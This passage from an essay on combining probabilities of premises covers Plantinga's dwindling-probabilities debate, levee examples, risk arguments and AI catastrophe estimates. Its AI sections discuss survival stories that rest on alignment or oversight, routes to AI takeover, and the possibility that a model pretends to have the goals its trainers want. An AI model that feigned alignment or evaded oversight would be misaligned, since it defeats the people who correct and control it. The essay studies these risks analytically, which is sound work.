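| 2 | 0.820 | 0.410 |
| 3 | 0.890 | 0.365 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.328 |
| 5 | 0.900 | 0.295 |
| 6 | 0.900 | 0.266 |

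Once the first lock has failed, the owner should be 0.9 sure that the locksmith was bad. The burglar's probability of getting past the second lock is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. After two failures, she should be almost sure that the locksmith was bad, and the remaining locks offer little protection. Somebody who judged each of the six locks separately and multiplied the results would get a probability that is far too low, even if each judgment was reasonable on its own.

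### Plantinga's dwindling probabilities

The fullest philosophical dispute about such products concerns the historical case for Christianity, an attempt to show that Christianity's central claims are probably true using only public evidence and treating the Bible like any other ancient book. In *Why Necessary?*, a section of *Warranted Christian Belief* (2000), Alvin Plantinga argued that this case is too weak to support belief. Plantinga is a Christian, but he held that Christian belief comes from the work of the Holy Spirit and does not need this kind of support.

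Plantinga introduced the method with an example about a party. Paul will be there with probability 0.9, and if he is, Eleonore will be there with probability 0.9, so the probability that she comes is at least 0.81. If she is there, Vonnie will be there with probability 0.8, and if Vonnie is, Jim will be there with probability 0.95, so the probability that Jim comes is at least 0.616. Plantinga wrote "at least" because any of them might come without the others.

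Plantinga then applied the method to an argument modelled on one by the philosopher Richard Swinburne. Its central claims are that human beings need salvation, that Jesus was God incarnate, that his death atoned for sin, and that salvation is open to everyone. Plantinga reached them in six steps. He estimated the probability of each step given our background knowledge and the earlier steps, and tried to be generous.

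| Step | Plantinga's estimate | Product of the low ends | Product of the midpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| God exists | 0.9 to 1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| God would make some revelation to humankind | 0.9 to 1 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Jesus's teachings can sensibly be extended to the central claims | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Jesus rose from the dead | 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| God raised him to endorse his teachings | 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
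| The extension of his teachings is true | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

Plantinga gave the results as at least 0.21 and at least 0.35 (the second is nearer 0.36). Using the top of every range gives only 0.58. He called it ludicrous to put real numbers on such things, but thought even vague reasoning should roughly follow the probability calculus. He concluded that, on this evidence alone, the sensible attitude would be agnosticism.

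In *Rationality and public evidence* (2001), Plantinga wrote that even a probability of 0.9 would not be enough for belief. Someone who hears that there is a 0.9 chance of rain should believe that rain is very likely, not that it will rain.

Plantinga called the problem the "principle of dwindling probabilities". Someone who has shown that a step is probable cannot add it to the background knowledge and then treat it as certain, but has to multiply the probabilities of the steps. The lottery paradox shows that Plantinga was right about this.

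### Long chains and other routes

Swinburne (2004) objected in *Response to Plantinga's Argument from "Dwindling Probabilities"* that Plantinga had acknowledged the words "at least" but then made no use of them. The product is the probability that all six steps are true, but the central claims could be true even if some steps were false. For example, God might have raised Jesus to endorse the teaching of the church Jesus founded, even if that teaching was not a sensible extension of Jesus's own.

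With Plantinga's numbers, other routes to the conclusion can raise its probability only so far. Christianity entails that God exists, that he would make a revelation, and that Jesus rose from the dead, so every route must include those three steps. Their midpoints multiply to about 0.63, if the resurrection is equally probable whether or not Jesus's teachings can be extended in the way described. The central claims could therefore have a probability anywhere from 0.36 to 0.63. Plantinga's argument does not show that they are improbable, but on his estimates they cannot be very probable.

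Swinburne's other objection was that long chains of reasoning often have very probable conclusions. Suppose someone randomly samples 90 widgets from a batch of 100 and finds that they are all red. A probability of 0.9 that the whole batch is red seems reasonable. By the chain rule, that 0.9 is the product of ten probabilities, each that one of the remaining widgets is red given that all those before it are red, so they must average nearly 0.99. They can be this high because the widgets are evidence about one another, as the locks were. Swinburne made a similar point about a page in a serious history of Julius Caesar. The whole page is less probable than its first sentence, but how much less depends on the evidence and on how well the sentences fit together.

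Craig (2020), in *Problem of Dwindling Probabilities*, gave the example of Cygnus X-1, which most astronomers think is a black hole. That conclusion depends on general relativity, estimates of the object's mass and size, and several other hypotheses. Craig argued that if six hypotheses each had a probability of 90%, the product would be too low for anyone to reasonably reach the conclusion. He took this as a sign that Plantinga's argument must contain a mistake.

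The example does not show that multiplying is a mistake. Six factors of 0.9 give 0.53, so an astronomer who is 0.95 sure that all six hypotheses are true must have factors averaging above 0.99. If the evidence justifies factors that high, the product is high too. The widget and Cygnus X-1 examples show that a chain's length alone is a poor guide to how probable its conclusion is. Plantinga's result depends on his assigning about 0.7 to the resurrection and about 0.8 to two other steps.

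### Evidence that raises the earlier steps

Timothy McGrew's *Has Plantinga refuted the historical argument?* (2004) began a debate with Plantinga over the structure of the argument. *The Argument from Miracles* (2009), written with Lydia McGrew, gives the fullest statement of his side. The McGrews' central objection is that good testimony that God raised Jesus from the dead is also evidence that God exists, since God must exist to perform a miracle. Plantinga chose his probability for God's existence before considering that testimony, and then treated it as a limit on everything that followed.

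The McGrews compare this to getting an email. In the morning, you have never heard of a philosopher called Alvin Plantinga and would think it unlikely that anyone fits his description. That evening, you receive a message from him. It would be absurd to let your morning estimate of how likely he is to exist limit how confident you can now be that he has written to you.

An example with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. Suppose that in the morning your credence that he exists is 0.2, and that if he exists, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance he will write today. If he doesn't write, there is a 1 in 1,000,000 chance such a message will arrive anyway, perhaps as a hoax. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, then gives:

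| Claim | Before the email | After the email |
|---|---|---|
| He exists | 0.2 | 0.996 |
| He exists and wrote to you today | 0.0002 | 0.995 |

The chain rule works in both columns, as long as all the factors in a product rest on the same evidence. In the evening, the probability that he exists is 0.996 and the probability that he wrote, given that he exists, is 0.999, so the probability of both is 0.996 × 0.999 = 0.995. Multiplying the morning probability that he exists, 0.2, by the evening's 0.999 gives 0.2, which is an error because the two factors rest on different evidence.

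Plantinga's argument fails at this step. He wrote that if we know only that God's existence is more probable than not, we could say no more than that about Christianity, even if every later step were certain. That is true if the probability of God's existence already takes the historical evidence into account, but not if it is based only on general considerations, such as the origin of the universe.

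Plantinga defended the limit in *Historical arguments and dwindling probabilities* (2006). In a passage that the McGrews quote, he imagines an agnostic who has a credence of 0.5 in God's existence and thinks the only alternative is naturalism, on which a resurrection is hardly possible. Even if the agnostic is 0.9999 sure that Jesus rose from the dead given that God exists, his credence in the resurrection can only be about 0.5. Lydia McGrew replied in *Pure philosophy of religion* (2010) that this confuses the agnostic's credence before considering the testimony with what it should be afterwards.

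The difference can be large when the figure is 0.9999. Suppose that, before hearing the testimony, the agnostic thought a resurrection unlikely even if God exists, and that false testimony is equally likely whether or not God exists. If the testimony makes him 0.9999 sure of the resurrection, supposing that God exists, then it must be roughly 10,000 times as probable if God exists as if God does not. An agnostic who began at 0.5 should then become about 0.9999 sure that God exists. To end at 0.5, he must have started at about 1 in 10,000, which few people would call agnosticism.

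Correcting the mistake makes little difference to Plantinga's original calculation, though. If the first two steps become certain, the product of the midpoints rises only from 0.36 to 0.40, because he had already put each at 0.95. Most of the loss comes from the later steps, especially his view that historians could not make the resurrection much more than 0.7 probable even if God exists. The McGrews think the testimony is far stronger than that, and the probability calculus cannot settle this historical disagreement.

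Swinburne agreed that evidence should enter in stages and said he had always argued this way, though he admitted that he had not made the probabilities explicit. In a later book, he supposed that God's existence has a probability of 0.5 on general evidence. He then added evidence about Jesus's life and reported resurrection, and argued that the probability of God's existence, the incarnation and the resurrection together was higher than 0.5. He also conceded that, on all the evidence, God's existence must be more probable than the three claims together. A conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts on the same evidence. This holds in the email example too, where 0.995 is less than 0.996.

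Craig reports that Plantinga accepted McGrew's analysis and said he had objected only to Swinburne's original version. This is hard to reconcile with the 2006 paper, in which he still insisted that one must first establish the probability of God's existence.

### How strong the evidence has to be

Thomas Crisp revived the argument in 2009 in a form that avoids the mistake. He accepted that a claim's prior probability, before the new evidence, does not usually limit its probability afterwards. But he argued that in this case it nearly does, because the historical evidence does little to support God's existence. The likelihood ratio measures that support by dividing the probability of the evidence if God exists by its probability if God does not. Crisp thought that nobody could say how likely a god would be to produce this kind of evidence, so the ratio was either unknowable or not far above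 1. A ratio of 2 raises the probability of God's existence from 0.5 to only 0.67. Swinburne had suggested a ratio of about 100 for a different comparison, between God having become incarnate and God not having done so. Crisp saw no principled reason to put that ratio nearer 100 than 2 or 5.

Lydia McGrew (2018), in *Of Generic Gods and Generic Men*, answered with another example of an email, from a stranger in Croatia. She imagines that she has never heard of the country and has no idea how likely a Croatian would be to write to her. She would still be right to conclude from the email that Croatians exist. One can often see that a ratio is large without knowing both of its parts, and she argues that the evidence for the resurrection would be extremely improbable if nothing supernatural had happened.

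She is right that Crisp cannot infer a small ratio from an unknown numerator. But a small denominator does not guarantee a large ratio, because the numerator may also be tiny. In the email case, we know that people often write to strangers, so the numerator is not too small. In the resurrection case, we need some idea of how likely God would be to raise this particular man, and Crisp's doubts apply to that too.

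The McGrews argue that the evidence could raise the probability of the resurrection from 10⁻⁴⁰ to about 0.9999, which requires a likelihood ratio of around 10⁴⁴ in its favour. An estimate of this size depends heavily on whether the witnesses were independent, and in 2025 the McGrews added a note directing readers to a fuller treatment of that question. Suppose thirteen witnesses each provide a ratio of 1,000. If their testimonies are independent, both given that the event happened and given that it did not, the combined ratio is 10³⁹. If twelve of them are only repeating what the first one said, the combined ratio is still 1,000.

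## When the conclusion holds although a premise fails

The resident's credence that the town will flood should be somewhat higher than her credence that all three premises are true, because the town could also flood in other ways. To work out how much higher, she has to keep three quantities apart:

- the probability that all the premises are true, which for her is 0.504 if she treats them as independent;
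- the strength of the argument, meaning the probability of the conclusion on the supposition that all the premises are true, which is 1 for any valid argument;
- the probability of the conclusion itself.

Let Q stand for "all the premises are true" and K for the conclusion. K can be true along with Q or without it, so P(K) = P(K and Q) + P(K and not Q). Applying the multiplication rule to each part gives the total-probability formula:

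P(K) = P(K | Q) × P(Q) + P(K | not Q) × P(not Q).

The hard term to estimate is P(K | not Q), because "some premise is false" covers several different cases. Suppose the resident thinks that a sound levee has an even chance of holding back a great flood, that a weak one has a 0.8 chance of holding back smaller floods, and that the town is safe if it acts.

| Case | Credence in the case | Credence in flooding, given the case | Product |
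|---|---|---|---|
| All three premises true | 0.504 | 1 | 0.504 |
| Great flood, sound levee, no action | 0.056 | 0.5 | 0.028 |
| Smaller floods only, weak levee, no action | 0.126 | 0.2 | 0.025 |
| Smaller floods only, sound levee, no action | 0.014 | 0 | 0 |
| The town has acted | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.557 |

Her credence in the conclusion is therefore about 0.56. P(K | not Q) is 0.053 / 0.496, or about 0.11.

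This term matters much more for other arguments. Charles, who found each premise of the kalām argument 60% convincing, might have a credence of 0.5 that the universe has a cause if at least one premise is false. If the premises are independent, his credence in the conclusion would be 0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.68.

The conclusion can also be less probable than the premises taken together if the argument is not valid. Suppose "weak" had its ordinary meaning, and a weak levee had a one-in-five chance of surviving a great flood. The argument's strength would fall to 0.8 and the resident's credence in the conclusion to about 0.46, while her credence in the premises together would stay at 0.504.

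### Judging arguments by Jeffrey's rule

One proposal in the literature on argumentation is to judge arguments by this formula, there called Jeffrey's rule. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used it to revise credences when new evidence makes a proposition more or less probable without settling whether it is true. Suppose an engineer inspects the levee and the resident's credence that it is weak drops from 0.9 to 0.6. The table gives her credence in flooding as 0.588 if the levee is weak and 0.28 if it is sound. Jeffrey's rule keeps these two conditional credences and changes only their weights, so her new credence in flooding is 0.6 × 0.588 + 0.4 × 0.28, or about 0.46. Using the rule would be a mistake if the engineer's visit also frightened the council into acting, because the conditional credences would then change too.

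Logicians traditionally call an argument sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In that case P(K | Q) and P(Q) are both 1, and the formula gives 1. The proposal extends this test to arguments that only partly pass it.

A version for intervals covers people who can give only a range for each number. The resident's three credences by themselves put P(Q) between 0.4 and 0.7. Suppose she also puts P(K | not Q) somewhere between 0.05 and 0.2. She applies the formula to each combination of end points and keeps the lowest and highest results:

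- lowest: 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.43;
- highest: 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76.

The premises alone allowed any value from 0.4 to 1, so even a rough opinion about the other ways the town could flood removes a good deal of the uncertainty. She must use matching values of P(Q) and P(not Q), since the two always add up to 1.

When people have only phrases such as "very likely" or "unconfirmed", the proposal replaces probabilities with a measure that ranks propositions without numbers. A council could use such a ranking to compare two conclusions, but not to decide whether a levee is worth its price.

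As a test of arguments, the formula is limited because an argument can score highly even if its premises contribute almost nothing. "The levee is made of earth, so the river will still exist next year" scores nearly 1 because the conclusion is nearly certain with or without the premise. To see what the premises contribute, one has to compare P(K | Q) with P(K | not Q). For the earlier levee argument, these are 1 and 0.11, so the premises matter a great deal.

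### A risk calculation that may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, applied the same formula to reports on unlikely catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the probability of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Writing X for the catastrophe and A for "the report's argument is sound", they pointed out that one in a billion is P(X | A), whereas the reader wants

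P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

If there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, P(X) is just over one in a million. This is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

One of their examples is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator at Brookhaven National Laboratory. Some people feared that it might produce a clump of "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into strange matter. Physicists replied that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in space all the time, and that any dangerous clumps would have ended up in stars and destroyed them. From the rate at which stars explode, they calculated a risk of less than two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in this argument. If each step had a one in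 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the probability of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk.

A flaw in a safety argument does not by itself show that the danger is real. The argument for the collider's safety did have a gap. When the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. But their corrected estimate of the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, lower than the original.

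P(X | not A) is therefore the weak point of the method. There is some evidence for P(not A), since one statistical model suggests that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. No similar evidence exists for P(X | not A), and Ord and colleagues chose one in a thousand only as an illustration. A reader who learns that the argument has failed has to rely on what she would have thought without it.

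The correction matters most when the calculated risk is tiny. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which a physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. A probability that small has practically no effect on P(X), which depends almost entirely on the chance that the physics is wrong. The same correction might change a risk of 10% only to 10.001%, so it makes little difference to forecasts of AI catastrophe of several per cent.

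Further arguments can reduce the second term if they do not share the first argument's weaknesses. The safety analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider had three parts, all of which would have to be wrong for the analysis to fail. Any black holes should evaporate. If they do not, they should keep an electric charge that makes them easy to stop. If they neither evaporate nor keep their charge, the long lives of certain stars show that they grow too slowly to matter.

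### Several routes to one catastrophe

An outcome is conjunctive if several things must all happen for it to occur, and disjunctive if any one of several is enough. A fault tree can combine the two. The levee argument's "and" gate covers only one route to a flood. The table of cases adds two more, and an "or" gate joins all three.

An AI catastrophe could probably also happen even if a premise in one argument for it is false, because there are several routes to it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* argues against multiplying the same list of factors for every route, because the routes have different causes and need different safeguards. An AI might pursue goals its developers did not intend, people might misuse an AI that works as intended, or competition might push companies into unsafe deployment.

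Suppose, for illustration, that there are three routes, each with three steps, and that each step has a probability of 0.4 given the steps before it. One route then has a probability of 0.4³, or 6.4%. The probability of catastrophe depends on how the routes are related:

| Relation between the routes | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Only one route exists | 6.4% |
| Three routes that share their first step and are otherwise independent | 16.3% |
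| Three independent routes | 18.0% |
| Three routes, no two of which can both occur | 19.2% |

Considering only one route to the conclusion, a common error in forecasting, would make the estimate too low by a factor of about three. The step the routes share, which might be that somebody builds a sufficiently powerful AI, makes a smaller difference here. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes such connections between routes and components as a central challenge for AI risk models.

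It can also be unclear which kind of gate belongs in the tree. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) includes four safety measures that developers might build into a self-improving AI. It leaves open which combination would make the AI's goals safe, and marks the uncertain gates "AND/OR?". Suppose each measure independently has a 0.5 chance of failing. If any one measure is enough, the goals are unsafe only if all four fail, which has a probability of 6.25%. If all four are necessary, a single failure makes the goals unsafe, and the probability is 93.75%. By comparison, changing one measure's chance of failure from 0 to 1 would move either figure by only 12.5 percentage points.

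### Survival stories

Most arguments for AI catastrophe list the premises that lead to it, as Joseph Carlsmith did in 2022. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, turned this around and asked what would have to happen for humanity to survive. They had in mind a period of a few thousand years, and counted near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures to survive. They described four "survival stories":

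- **Technical plateau.** Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AI arrives, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight.** Its goals do not prevent this, but people can reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

Humanity survives if any one of the four stories succeeds, so it is destroyed only if all four fail. By the chain rule, the probability of destruction is the product of four failure probabilities, each conditional on the failure of the earlier stories. Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing up to four biased coins, where humanity survives as soon as one lands heads. They calculated this probability for several imaginary forecasters. The middle columns of the table give the probability that each story succeeds if the earlier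 ones have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity is destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| "Alignment fan" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| "Cultural plateau fan" | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

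A hesitant pessimist who gives each story a probability between 0.05 and 0.25 ends up with a probability of destruction between 32% and 81% (the paper mistakenly gives 24% for the lower figure). The pessimist considers destruction 6,561 times as likely as the strong optimist does, although they differ only by a factor of nine on each story. But the optimist considers survival only about three times as likely as the pessimist does.

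Cappelen and colleagues concluded that the risk is probably at least 5%. Someone who gives the two plateaus together an 80% chance still gives extremely powerful AI a 20% chance. She can put the risk of destruction below 5% only if she is more than 75% confident that alignment or oversight will succeed. They thought such confidence was hard to justify, given the problems each story faces. The arithmetic is correct, but the argument applies only to people who accept the 20%. Someone who is 95% sure of a plateau already puts the risk at 5% or less before considering alignment.

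### Whether the stories fail together

Cappelen and colleagues argued that the challenges to each story are "structurally independent". A technical plateau would have to overcome the recent trend in AI capabilities, a ban would have to stop an international race, alignment would have to avoid conflicts over resources and control, and oversight would have to work through fallible people and equipment. The chain rule holds without this independence, but anyone choosing the numbers has to account for dependence. The formula uses the probability that oversight works given that nobody has managed to stop or align the AI, and someone who judges oversight at 0.5 in general can easily forget that condition.

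The error could be large. Suppose a forecaster gives each story a 0.5 chance but thinks one hidden factor affects them all, as the locksmith affected the locks. If each story fails with probability 0.9 in a bad world and 0.1 in a good one, and the two worlds are equally likely, the probability that all four fail is 32.8%, about five times the moderate optimist's figure. If only alignment and oversight share the factor, the probability that all four fail is 10.25%.

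Alignment and oversight seem to be connected. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledged that an AI in strategic conflict with humanity would be harder to both align and control. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, added that people would probably use AI to oversee AI, which works only if the overseer is aligned. He assumed that half of oversight's chance of success depends on such methods. If alignment has failed, that chance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the moderate optimist's figure rises by half, from 6.25% to 9.375%. Treating some oversight methods as dependent on a ban raises it to 10.4%.

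These figures are illustrations at best. The moderate optimist's 0.5 was already conditional on alignment failing, so Grossi's correction applies only to someone who forgot that condition. His assumptions also conflict. He treats AI-based oversight as working exactly when alignment succeeds, which gives it a probability of 0.5 once the plateaus have failed. That would account for all of the 0.5 assigned to oversight, leave no probability for other methods, and raise the risk to 12.5%.

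Other connections could run in either direction. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety technology that prevents an AI from destroying a city in 2030. Because there is no disaster, there is no ban, and a more powerful system destroys humanity in 2040. In this scenario, early success at oversight makes a cultural plateau less likely. Grossi imagines a ban that cuts off research funding but does not hold, so powerful AI arrives anyway and the methods for controlling it are out of date. Both scenarios are plausible, but neither comes with evidence of how often it would happen.

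There is slightly more evidence within alignment, where developers hope that several imperfect techniques will compensate for one another's failures. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, point out that if ten safeguards each have a 0.1 chance of failing, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion if they are independent, but 0.1 if they always fail together. They checked seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the cheapest techniques (training on human ratings, training on AI ratings, and having a weaker supervisor train a stronger model) shared five of the seven weaknesses, including the possibility that a model might pretend to have the goals its trainers want. Dangerous generalization from training to new situations threatened six of the seven techniques. Dung and Mai reached these conclusions by argument,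 not by measuring failures, and left out monitoring and other forms of oversight. Their results are a reason not to multiply the failure rates of similar training methods, but provide little evidence about whether alignment and oversight fail together.

### Stories nobody listed

Counting survival stories and counting premises for catastrophe both give the risk as a product, and negating a premise turns it into a survival story. The two methods differ in how they treat possibilities that nobody has listed. In an argument from premises, these count as survival, so the product is a lower limit on the risk, whereas with survival stories they count as destruction, so the product is an upper limit. Leonard Dung made this point in a reply to Cappelen and colleagues. His example is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop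 it. Humanity survives in that world, but not through oversight in any normal sense.

Adding a fifth story called "anything else" does not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the probability of possibilities they have not thought of. Grossi shows how arbitrary the result would be. Giving "anything else" a 50% chance halves the moderate optimist's 6.25% risk, but if it contains four separate stories with a 50% chance each, the risk falls to 0.39%.

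In their response, Cappelen and colleagues accepted that their figure is an upper limit and were happy to add Dung's example as a fifth story, but doubted that they had missed much. They compared their method to predicting whether a friend will come to a party by listing the reasons he might not, such as illness or a better party. The list is incomplete, but it would be odd if he stayed away for a reason not on it. However, people have no experience of civilizations surviving extremely powerful AI that is comparable to their experience of friends missing parties.

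The total-probability formula shows what else the upper limit assumes. Let D be the destruction of humanity and F the failure of all four stories:

P(D) = P(D | F) × P(F) + P(D | not F) × P(not F).

Cappelen and colleagues set P(D | F) to 1 and P(D | not F) to 0. Dung's example is a reason to lower the first. The second is 0 by definition, since every story ends in survival, but a forecaster may use a looser definition. She might take "alignment" to mean that AI does what its users want, and a terrorist group could use such an AI to destroy humanity. If the moderate optimist's P(D | F) is really 0.8 and P(D | not F) is 0.02, the risk is 0.05 + 0.019, or about 6.9%. Raising P(D | not F) to 0.02 adds more risk than lowering P(D | F) to 0.8 removes, because not F has a probability of nearly 94%. When P(D | not F) is above 0, 6.25% is no longer an upper limit on the risk.

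Dung recommends making both kinds of estimate and comparing them. If someone's premises for catastrophe give its probability a lower limit of 10% and her survival stories give it an upper limit of 6.25%, at least one of her numbers is wrong.

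## Restating a credence as a claim about frequencies

Every calculation so far has taken the resident's three figures as given. Someone who insists on restating credences as frequencies would ask her for the frequency or chance behind each figure before she combined them. Supporters of this approach disagree about how much it rules out, and the strictest would not assign a probability even to the next flood.

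### Whether a single case has a probability

On the simplest frequency theory, a probability is a proportion of actual cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits this theory to the logician John Venn, who discussed the proportion of boys and girls among births and wrote that "probability is nothing but that proportion".

The mathematician Richard von Mises instead defined probability for infinite sequences of results that he called collectives. In a collective, the relative frequency of each result approaches a limit. The limit must also be the same in any subsequence chosen by a rule that uses only earlier results. Strictly alternating heads and tails do not form a collective, because taking every other toss gives all heads or all tails. The second condition matters for the resident's flood premise, because her 0.8 assumes that a great flood is equally likely every year, whatever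 happened in other years. If great floods came in runs, they would be more frequent in the years just after a great flood than in other years, and the figure would be wrong.

For von Mises, a probability belongs to the whole sequence, not to any member of it. An insurer can know what share of 40-year-old men die within a year, but the phrase "probability of death", applied to one person, "has no meaning at all for us". He also refused to apply his theory to whether Napoleon was a historical person or a solar myth. By this standard, the resident's flood premise has no probability either, because she is asking about the next 30 years, not 30-year periods in general.

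Hans Reichenbach agreed that probabilities are frequencies, but he wanted to explain how people can reasonably act on single cases. He proposed that they make "posits". A posit is a statement that a person treats as true when making a decision, without knowing whether it is, as a gambler does in backing a horse. The resident can posit that a great flood will come in the next 30 years and give the posit a weight of 0.8, the proportion of 30-year periods that have such a flood. The weight is how often she would be right if she kept making posits of this kind. Reichenbach regarded talk of a single case's own probability as a useful fiction.

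Philosophers call the step from a class to one of its members direct inference. In 1974, Henry Kyburg, who devised the lottery paradox, made the first attempt to give it firm logical foundations. John Pollock, who proposed the weakest-premise rule, built on Kyburg's work. In *Probable Probabilities* (2007), Pollock distinguished "indefinite" probabilities, which concern a kind of thing, from "definite" ones, which concern a particular thing. In his example, 9% of cars of an imaginary make have defective door locks. If an owner finds that her own car's lock is broken, the definite probability that it is defective becomes 1, while the indefinite probability for cars of that make is still 0.09. She needs the definite probability to decide whether to trust her lock. On this view a single case does have a probability, but people have to derive it from what they know about a class.

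Pollock took the indefinite probability of heads to be the proportion of heads among all physically possible flips, not just the actual ones. He included possible flips because a coin flipped once and then destroyed can be fair, although its actual frequency of heads is 0 or 1. There are infinitely many physically possible flips, so the proportion cannot be found by counting. He admitted that it is probably impossible to specify the right way of measuring it without already using the notion of probability.

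### The levee premises restated

The flood premise is the easiest to restate. It becomes "Four in five 30-year periods on this river include a flood above the levee's design height", which hydrologists can check against the records. Von Mises would accept this as a claim about periods in general, Reichenbach would let the resident apply it to the coming 30 years, and Kyburg and Pollock would let her infer a probability for those years from it. It could still be misleading if, for example, a new dam upstream has made the old records a poor guide to future floods.

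The levee premise is harder to restate as a frequency. "Nine in ten levees of this age and construction are weak" has the right form, but most levees have never been through a flood that would show whether they are weak. Those that have may be unusual, because they stand on rivers that flood often. The resident has also seen water seeping through the bank, which is not reflected in this frequency. She could narrow the class to levees that seep after a storm, but then she might find only a handful. Stating a chance instead does not help, because any chance that this levee is weak is now 0 or 1.

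The council premise has no obvious reference class. Suppose 85% of all threatened towns did nothing for 30 years, but only 50% did nothing among those whose council had already paid for an engineer's report. If this council has paid for a report but has also voted down every large project for a decade, neither figure seems right. The resident reached her 0.7 by judging how such facts balance, not by reading it off a list.

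She might call 0.7 the chance of inaction instead. On one theory, a chance is a propensity, a tendency in a physical situation to produce a certain outcome, and some versions give propensities to single cases. The philosopher Karl Popper had in mind examples such as a radium atom with a one-half chance of decaying within 1,600 years. Physics supplies that figure, and physicists can test it on other atoms, but nobody has a comparable theory of town councils. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Donald Gillies's objection that claims about single-case propensities cannot be tested. The claim that one council has a 0.7 tendency to do nothing on one occasion seems a clear example.

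A strict supporter of restatement would therefore leave the council out of the calculation. If the levee and the flood are independent, the two remaining premises have a joint probability of 0.72, compared with 0.504 for all three. The figure is higher because the resident has stopped counting one of her doubts. It could serve as an estimate of how likely the town is to flood if it does nothing, but the probability that all three premises are true could be anywhere from 0 to 0.72.

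### Counting all three in one class

Suppose the resident does find a frequency for each premise. One survey examined 1,000 levees and found 900 weak. Another looked at 100 thirty-year periods and found a great flood in 80 of them. A third followed ten councils, seven of which did nothing. All three frequencies may be accurate, but no joint frequency follows from them, because the surveys have no cases in common.

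She could construct a joint frequency by combining each levee with each period and each council. Of the million combinations, 900 × 80 × 7 = 504,000 have a weak levee, a great flood and an idle council. Their share is 0.504, the product of the three frequencies. Pollock pointed out that this count doesn't assume independence. But the combinations are not real towns, each of which has its own levee, river and council. A town too poor to repair its levee may also be too poor to do anything about its river.

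The joint frequency has to come from a single class of cases, where all three premises can be true or false of the same case. One such class is towns behind levees, each observed for 30 years. Suppose there are 1,000 of these towns. The levee was weak in 900, a great flood came in 800, and the town did nothing in 700. The table shows two ways these groups could overlap.

| Towns | If the three are unrelated | If smaller floods frighten councils |
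|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| With a weak levee | 900 | 900 |
| With a weak levee and a great flood | 720 | 720 |
| With both, and no action | 504 | 468 |

Each column is an instance of the chain rule. In the right-hand column, (900/1,000) × (720/900) × (468/720) = 468/1,000, where the last factor, 0.65, is the conditional frequency of inaction. The limits from the matchbox also hold, so at least 400 of the towns must satisfy all three premises and have flooded.

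Frequencies obey the same rules as credences, so restating credences as frequencies does not change the formula for combining premises. The disagreement is about which premises can be assigned a probability and where the joint probability comes from.

Someone who had followed 1,000 similar towns could also count how many flooded, and would hardly need the premises. People usually break an argument into premises because they lack such a record for the conclusion. They have some separate information about levees, rivers and councils, so frequencies for the individual premises are easier to find, but the joint frequency is missing.

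### Presuming independence

Three premises can be true or false in eight combinations, and a person needs seven probabilities to determine the probabilities of all eight. With 300 propositions there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations, more than the estimated number of elementary particles in the universe. Nobody could learn that many frequencies or hold that many credences. Pollock called this the problem of sparse probability knowledge. In practice, people supply the missing probabilities by assuming that propositions are independent whenever they see no connection between them, often apologetically.

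Pollock thought they had no need to apologize, and he based his defence on a theorem about counting. In the example of the 1,000 towns, there are many ways to choose which 900 have weak levees and which 800 have a great flood. The number with both can be anything from 700 to 800, but in more than 99% of the choices it is between 710 and 730, close to the 720 that independence would give. As the number of towns grows, nearly all the choices give a proportion with both that is as close as one likes to the product of the two separate proportions. Pollock extended the result to infinite classes and concluded that, given the separate frequencies and no other relevant information, it is reasonable to expect the joint frequency to be their product.

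Better information overrides the presumption of independence, for example when two properties occur only within some smaller class. Among living things, only animals have hair or four legs. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10% of living things have hair, 20% have four legs and 40% are animals. Treating the two properties as independent among living things gives 2% with both. But 25% of animals have hair and 50% have four legs, so treating them as independent among animals gives 12.5% of animals with both, or 5% of all living things. Pollock's rules favour the second answer because it uses more information.

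The same theorem supports a presumption about irrelevant details. If 7% of 20-year-old male drivers in Maryland have an accident in a given year, learning that one of them has a girlfriend called Martha should not change the figure for him. Pollock showed that this presumption is equivalent to the one about independence.

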